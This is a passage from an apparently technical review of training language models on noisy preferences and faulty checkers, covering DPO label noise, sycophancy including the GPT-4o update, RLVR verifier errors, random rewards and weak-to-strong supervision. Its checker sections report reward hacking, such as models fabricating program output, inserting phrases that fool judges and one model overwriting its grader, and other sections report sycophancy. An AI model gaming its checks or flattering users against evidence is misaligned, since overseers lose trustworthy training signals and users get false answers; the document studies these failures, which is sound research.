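| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| *Where the model settles* | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary DPO already reproduces the 20% of flipped labels, and label smoothing mixes in another 20%, so using it means trusting the labels less. The corrected loss gives more weight to the majority preference, and so recovers the preference that careful raters would have shown. But it also makes a flipped label push the model harder in the wrong direction. That push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), here 0.33, so a pair whose only label is wrong keeps pushing the model the wrong way throughout training. Chowdhury and colleagues rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones across the whole dataset.

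They set aside the third method because its average loss differs from the clean loss. In this example, though, the minimum of its loss is in the right place, and the method gives little weight to a label to which the model assigns a very low probability.

Even a perfect correction for flipped labels can't restore the information lost to the flips. By one bound, learning from labels with flip rate ε takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as learning from clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

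Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on a small model, GPT-2 Large, that learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons. They flipped 40% of the labels and used a separate classifier to score the results from 0 to 1. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83, and the corrected loss 0.99. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model, scoring 0.87 against 0.78 for ordinary RLHF, but the correction scored 0.94. The correction requires the flip rate, which they suggest choosing by cross-validation.

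### How much label noise hurts

In later experiments, randomly flipping labels also harmed the trained model, though moderate noise did limited damage. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels cut DPO's win rate on a standard chatbot test by 8.7%. The win rates of three methods that weight individual words in the answers fell by 2.9% to 5.4%.

Protecting against noise can hurt performance when there is little of it, which is the usual drawback of trusting a signal too little. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested a cautious variant of DPO at several noise levels. When another model judged the answers, the variant generally did worse than competing methods at low noise and better at high noise.

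Accuracy on held-out comparisons can fail to show the damage from noise. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that as noise increased, a model became slightly more accurate at predicting preferences, but the answers it wrote won less often.

Changing λ does not remove the need to deal with flipped labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that a smaller λ makes DPO more stable when the data contain poor answers, plausibly because the model can then move further from a starting model that learned from those answers, but DPO remained vulnerable to flipped pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists other methods that try to find the bad labels by filtering out uncertain comparisons, treating wrong labels as rare outliers, or detecting and reversing them.

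### Errors that raters share

All these experiments flipped labels at random, but real raters also share mistakes. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) represents both cognitive errors and social biases with a single flip rate below one half. Even if that rate is right on average, it can be badly wrong for a particular kind of question.

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped overall, but when a user states a false belief, raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 70% of the time. Ordinary DPO learns a 70% preference for agreement. Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduces it to 62%, which still favours agreement. The corrected loss raises it to 83%, because it treats most of the labels favouring the true answer as flipped.

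A shared bias needs a correction aimed at the feature that causes it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, which is a penalty on agreeing answers. In the over-optimisation example at 1/λ = 1, subtracting 0.30 from the reward of every agreeing answer keeps agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 58%. To apply the penalty, engineers must be able to recognise agreement. They must also know when the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage agreeing with users who are right.

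Raters can also misjudge the learner's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car steers imprecisely, learning from that preference may cause it to drive off the cliff.

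In a simulated grid with two cliff squares, one study varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater assumed it would. An agent with perfect control earned 7.92 when the rater knew this, but 1.71 when the rater assumed that 30% of its moves were random. An agent that moved at random half the time earned −7.36 with a correct rater and −8.45 with one who assumed perfect control. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the rater assumed perfect control than when the rater was correct. The study also proves that, under simplified conditions, misjudging the value of one action by δ reduces what the trained agent earns by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 10δ when γ = 0.9.

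Dandekar and colleagues also showed people videos of a simulated car before asking them to choose between faster and more cautious driving. The analysis included only answers that the 138 participants were extremely confident about. People who had watched the car crash chose caution more often than those who had watched it drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched nothing. The researchers suggest telling raters about the agent's limitations or regularly showing them its current behaviour. Modelling the raters with a flip rate would not correct this error, since they may judge the driving itself well.

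### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user against the evidence, is the best-measured case of a language model trusting people too much. Preference data is part of the cause. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, cite evidence that both human raters and reward models give higher scores to answers that affirm the user.

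It is less clear whether preference training creates sycophancy or only strengthens it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2022 study found large models already agreed with users' opinions before preference training, and that the training neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. A rerun on OpenAI's models found hardly any sycophancy until later training. The disagreement is partly about measurement. Asking "Are you sure?" makes chatbots abandon between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

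In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

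When training adds up several rewards, the weight on each one acts as an exponent on that source. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, and users' ratings put agreement 1.5 points above the correction. Agreement earns the higher total reward once the weight on the ratings exceeds two thirds of the weight on the main signal, even if the main signal hasn't changed.

The tests before release didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the automatic evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval was weak evidence that the model had not learned to seek approval, because it came from much the same biased source as the training signal.

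### Belief changes compared with Bayes's rule

A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be responding sensibly, since the user may know something the model doesn't. Calling the change excessive requires an estimate of how much the answer should have changed.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, calculated how much language models should trust advice. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded the probability it gave each answer. The model then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and answered again. The researchers showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

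When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes's rule allows, and agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far. For example, a model that is 80% sure and gets opposing advice from an adviser with 70% accuracy should fall to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large takes it to 37%, so it changes its answer. Raising the adviser's likelihood ratio to the power of about 2.3 in Bayes's rule would have the same effect. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which makes the advice worthless, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

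When the model could see its own earlier answer, opposing advice changed that answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Without any advice, seeing the answer left the model overconfident by 21 percentage points. After allowing for this boost in confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model still gave opposing advice twice the weight it should have. The same model can therefore give too much weight both to its own earlier answer and to criticism of it, which a single measure of trust would miss.

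For questions without an agreed answer, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, judge each model against its own stated probabilities. They ask the model for its prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior these imply, and compare it with the posterior the model states. They then add an opinion, attributed to either a third party or the user. Attributing it to the user rather than the third party multiplied the odds the model gave that opinion by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for the smallest Llama model. The researchers count this extra shift as sycophancy, though a user may sometimes know more than a stranger.

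Stating the user's opinion, compared with giving none, increased the error when a model had already moved too far and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. The increase follows from arithmetic, because Atwell and colleagues looked at cases where the estimate was too high and then rose further. The reduction shows that the user's opinion seldom pushed the estimate far past the correct value, though shifting toward a user's opinion is a bad reason for a model to become more accurate.

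Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether models defer to users in order to please them. They gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, factual questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. This is evidence that the models weren't deliberately seeking approval, but preference training could still have taught them a habit of deferring that persists when the user won't see the answer.

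### Rejecting correct corrections

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by never changing its answers. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many valid corrections.

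Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of change, even when they mentioned only the user. Across interventions on the four models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in each of two small open models. General ability hardly changed, but the models became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers instead selected weights that supported accepting such information, about a third were the same as those selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to depend on some of the same weights but not all.

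Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the trade-off during DPO training. They counted how often four small models abandoned a correct answer under pressure without evidence, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. Before any extra training, the models on average abandoned correct answers 17% to 74% of the time and corrected wrong ones 54% to 64% of the time. All four corrected themselves less often when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. Qwen3-8B's correction rate fell from 54% to 40%, which shows too little trust in a user who had supplied good evidence.

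Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset cut yielding by 33 percentage points, but it also cut warranted corrections by about 50. Training the same model to accept evidence on mathematics problems raised corrections by 15 points and yielding by 12. There was no such trade-off on questions about obscure people and works, where training against pressure reduced Llama's yielding by 42 points and increased its corrections by about 10. Training for both goals at once improved both on three of the four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training. Ma and colleagues also count some small changes as trade-offs, including a fall of 3 points in one of two measures of correction.

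Making a model less responsive overall can't solve this, for the same reason that a single exponent can't remove one bad rating from a set of good ones. The model has to tell supported objections from unsupported ones, and reasoning seems to help. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that models yield more often when their first answer was wrong, and that reasoning before answering protects correct answers more than incorrect ones. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), yielding and self-correction rose and fell together only when a length limit cut the model's reasoning short. When the model had enough room to reason, the two no longer moved together, and self-correction became the larger effect.

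Some pushback is useful even when it contains no new information. A model that is right 80% of the time and abandons a tenth of its correct answers when challenged loses 8 correct answers in every 100, but it breaks even if challenges also lead it to correct 8 of its 20 wrong answers. On a test that counts only abandoned answers, the model would count as sycophantic whether it corrected none of the 20 or all of them.

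## Training against a checker that makes mistakes

When a question has a definite answer, a program can replace the human rater. It compares the model's answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open models that reason step by step learn this way. These checkers also make mistakes, but the standard algorithm rewards every answer that passes and has no setting for how reliable the checker is.

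### Group-normalised updates

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It repeats four steps for each question:

1. The model writes several answers, often eight or sixteen.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
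4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Random errors and the J result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do to these updates. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and m the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average, and a wrong one earns f. Subtracting the group's average lowers both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at

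J = (1 − m) − f

which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Statisticians call it Youden's index. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the difference in advantage J/σ.

Suppose that the model writes only two kinds of answer, right and wrong, and let p be the share that are wrong. With small updates and large groups, p changes at the rate

−(learning rate) × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

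Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If J is zero, the share drifts, and if J is negative, it rises toward one. The last factor makes progress slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a model that never writes a right answer does not improve at all.

The table works through two faulty checkers, for a model that gets a quarter of its answers right.

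| | Perfect checker | f = 0.2, m = 0.3 | f = 0.6, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average reward for a right answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | 1.73 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.27 | 0.05 |

With the first faulty checker, the difference in advantage is 1.07 instead of 2.31, so the model learns a little less than half as fast. With the second, wrong answers slowly become more common.

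The second checker accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones, so a pass is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. A Bayesian learner that knew these error rates could still learn from the checker, but GRPO rewards answers that pass.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They trained it on 10,239 problems, randomly reversed the test results at chosen rates, and used no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

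| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely moved at zero, and lost nearly all its ability at −0.1.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict that errors disappear faster when the checker makes only false positives. The start of training explains the result better. Most answers are wrong then, so a checker that makes only false negatives accepts very few answers, which makes σ small and J/σ large. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. Groups of eight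 shrink this advantage to about 25%, because with only false negatives most groups contain no accepted answer and have no effect. The measured difference is also only 1.4 points, from one pair of settings.

### Limits of the J result

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy, provided J is positive. Their runs were too short to show this. After 1,410 steps, the models trained on noisy verdicts were still 2 to 6 points behind, and the researchers make no claim about where those models would have finished. If a developer's budget runs out before a model catches up, the developer is left with the lower accuracy.

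With a KL penalty, a model trained against an imperfect checker stays less accurate than one trained against a perfect checker, however long training runs. Training settles where the pull towards the starting model balances the push from the rewards, and a smaller J weakens that push. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy and the penalty would let a perfect checker bring it to 93%. By the formula that Rad and colleagues give, the checker with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3 would bring it to only about 82%.

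J also doesn't capture differences between models. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4. In another study, which used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study left out GRPO's usual cap on the size of updates, and restoring it recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the set-up.

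### Error rates of real checkers

Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates for three kinds of checker: rules that compare an answer with a key, tests that run a program, and language models acting as judges. The table shows three cases for which they report both rates.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
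| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A simple one may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. On average, they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In a sample of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of reworded correct answers. Rule checkers occasionally accept wrong answers too. One accepted any answer that was off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

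Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, eighty times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks sampled. That figure is the share of tasks with a loophole, not the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In one audit, 62% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

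Model judges also usually err towards accepting answers, and some accept answers with no content. When the answer was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. These are all 2024 models, but size alone didn't make a judge safer. AceMath-7B-RM errs the other way, rejecting far more right answers than it accepts wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on what kind of checker it is.

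All three values of J in the table are well above zero, so if the errors were random, any of these checkers would work with enough training.

### Errors that depend on content

Egashira and colleagues ran a controlled test of what happens when a checker's errors are not random. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, a task for which a program can always compute the correct answer. They built faults into the checker one at a time. In the random conditions, the checker reversed half its verdicts on either wrong or right answers. In the others, it either rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark, accepted wrong answers within 10% of the correct value, or accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

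| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts near misses | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
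| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though rejecting half the correct answers left OLMo3-7B 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The formatting fault did little lasting harm because each model stopped using the mark and then learned normally.

Training plateaued when the checker accepted near misses and when it rewarded the word "Certainly". By about step 50, the checker that allowed near misses was accepting almost every answer. The answers in each group then received identical rewards, so all the advantages were zero and learning stalled. The models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the front of a mostly sound calculation and earned the reward whether or not the result was right.

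The word "python" caused a collapse because, along with it, the models learned to write a short program and make up its output, since they could not run it. These answers always passed, while honest calculations passed only when they were right. Honest calculations therefore received below-average rewards, and training made them rarer. Once nearly every answer contained the word, no reward differences remained to make honest calculations more common again. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

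To separate plateaus from collapses, they defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo3-7B with about sixty different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase that the checker accepts | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
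|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "To the result" appears in ordinary worked solutions, so the model kept solving problems while it received the undeserved reward. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating them instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also a bad sign, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it as its arithmetic improved.

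The effect also depends on how reliably the trick works. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not use the trick. A trick that works half the time brings less reward than doing the arithmetic once the model gets more than half its sums right.

### Exploitation of real checkers

Egashira and colleagues planted the faults they studied, but models have found similar ones in real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five out of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the habit became fixed within about 170 steps. Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite the program that graded it, did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the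 problems.

A false positive that the model can't produce at will does much less harm. One study trained a model against programming tests known to have gaps. Training reward rose 8.4 points more than it should have, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the share of passes due to the gaps had not grown after 800 steps. Wrong answer keys are a middle case. When researchers used the model's own mistakes as the wrong keys, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

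### Why a low error rate at the start is weak protection

In the "reason step by" run, the checker at first accepted all right answers and at most about 15% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.85 or higher. The random-error theory predicts nearly normal learning at that level, but accuracy ended at 2%. Egashira and colleagues also built a checker that rejected every answer in English. It rejected almost all right answers at the start, so its J was close to zero, yet both models learned. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

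J depends on both the checker and the answers, and training changes the answers. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers use a trick that always passes, and that each update multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.1. The trick reaches half of all answers after about 48 updates and 99% after about 96. Starting at 0.1% would add only about 24 updates. Because the growth compounds, the starting rate has little effect on how long the trick takes to spread, but it has a large effect on the chance of noticing the trick beforehand. A sample of 100 answers would contain no example of a 1% trick 37% of the time.

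Real training is less regular than this. A rare trick appears in few groups, and honest answers improve before it can spread, as happened with "let me verify". Training can't reward a trick that the model never tries. An instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 never wrote the word "python", so the fault that ruined the other two models did not affect it. But a model can learn a trick from examples. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

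Training can even go worse with a checker that makes fewer mistakes. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and made two versions, one that accepted near misses only above the right answer and one that accepted them only below. Both made strictly fewer mistakes than the original but did more damage, especially to OLMo3-7B, probably because one-sided errors push the model towards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

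Measuring a checker's accuracy before training is still somewhat useful. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a fine-tuned judge that beat rule checkers on a fixed set of answers gave worse results in training, because the model learned to fool it. In another study, a checker far more accurate than the usual rules added only 0.8 points when used as the reward.

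Checking is difficult partly because a stronger model makes more convincing mistakes. In a test outside training, the share of wrong answers that one judge caught without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the model being tested improved. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet directly measured how often ordinary checkers miss a model's exploitable errors as training goes on. Developers would need to check the verdicts during training as well as before it. Correcting the model's updates on the assumption of a fixed error rate doesn't address this problem.

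### The dispute over random rewards

Random rewards can improve a model's score, even though a checker that assigns them has a J of zero and the model should learn nothing from it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect answer key raised it by 24.1. Random rewards brought no such gains to Llama and OLMo2 models.

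Their explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, without running the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and at most 35% of the time without. After training with random rewards, over 90% of answers contained code. Shao and colleagues also raised the score by rewarding only the presence of the word "python". The same word ruined the models in the decimal task, where writing code was associated with wrong answers.

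To explain why random rewards would strengthen a habit, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far one round of updates can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of one). With the usual cap of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This favours what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance, and the gains were no longer reliable.

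Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and saw nearly the reverse. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it sometimes got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. Random rewards also helped a strong version of Llama and did little for a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their learning signal. This can explain why a strong model suffers less but not why it improves, because in their own theoretical model right answers have an average advantage of zero under random rewards, however strong the language model is.

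A third explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, and only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also found that part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to a prompt format that had lowered its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object on similar grounds that trained models should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

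Memorised test questions can't explain the newest results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used artificially generated problems and saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. They gave two versions the same answers and random rewards. The version from the end of general training scored 2.5%, while one that had seen a little more data, selected for quality and for particular tasks, scored 13.5%.

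| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final score, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 80% |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points | 57% |

The later version gained more from identical material, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains. The starting model also matters, as does the prompt. Another version started at 20.5% and reached up to 68.5% when the questions were strings of random tokens, as long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, it never went above 23%.

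The best scores overstate the gains, because each is the highest of 16 or more runs and the average gain was far smaller. Random rewards push each run in an arbitrary direction, and picking the best run by its test score uses knowledge of the right answers that the rewards lacked. The averages still rose, which a J of zero doesn't predict. Mao and colleagues think that random updates sometimes strengthen a skill the model has but rarely uses. This fits their data and the Qwen results, but it doesn't explain why the updates strengthen such skills more often than they weaken them.

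The dispute affects how to read other studies of faulty checkers. If rewarding answers by coin toss can add 21 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a similar rise under a new checker is hardly evidence that the checker works. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family. In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues say that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability, and they advise testing new training methods on several kinds of model.

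## Learning from a supervisor weaker than the learner

An overseer may be worse at the task than the learner. People would be in this position if they had to judge a million lines of code from a model that programs better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying the problem with a small language model in place of the people. Their experiment has three steps:

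1. Train a small model, the teacher, on true labels, and have it label new questions.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

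### Surpassing the teacher, then copying it

Burns and colleagues trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller ones. The largest model had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between their teacher's performance and their own performance when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, this share, called the performance gap recovered (PGR), was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The PGR was only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

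A student can surpass its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs from its original training data, so the teacher's labels mainly have to show it which task to perform. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

Longer training can undo the benefit. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but Burns and colleagues needed true labels to find that moment. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels gained only about 5 points. In chess, some students with very weak teachers ended up worse than the same model with no training on the labels.

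Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may be easier than the problem it is meant to represent. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than these students copied a small model's errors. The students were also trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, which won't exist for tasks beyond human ability.

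### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, the auxiliary confidence loss is

(1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to a firm yes or no. The loss is equivalent to training the student towards a single target probability:

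target = (1 − α) × w + α × h

where w is the teacher's probability for "yes", and h is 1 if the student currently says yes and 0 if it says no. The weight α sets how much the student trusts itself rather than the label. At 0 it follows the teacher, and at 1 it ignores the teacher. A likelihood exponent below 1 also weakens the label, but the confidence loss goes further by treating the student's own guess as evidence.

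Suppose that the right answer is yes, and that the student rounds at 0.5.

| | Teacher's probability for yes | Student's probability for yes | Target at α = 0 | Target at α = 0.5 | Target at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher wrong, student right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Teacher right, student wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The extra term protects a correct answer from a bad label in the first row but reinforces a mistake in the second. There, the student was only slightly inclined towards no and the teacher was 90% sure of the correct answer, yet at α = 0.75 training pushes the student from 0.4 down to 0.23. The loss treats both cases the same way because it contains no information about whether the student or the teacher is right.

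Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. In the second row of the table, the label can change the student's answer to yes only while α is below 0.44, which for the largest students is the first 12% of training. The limit is somewhat looser in real training, because training on other questions also changes the student's answer, and because Burns and colleagues moved the rounding point so that half of each batch counted as yes.

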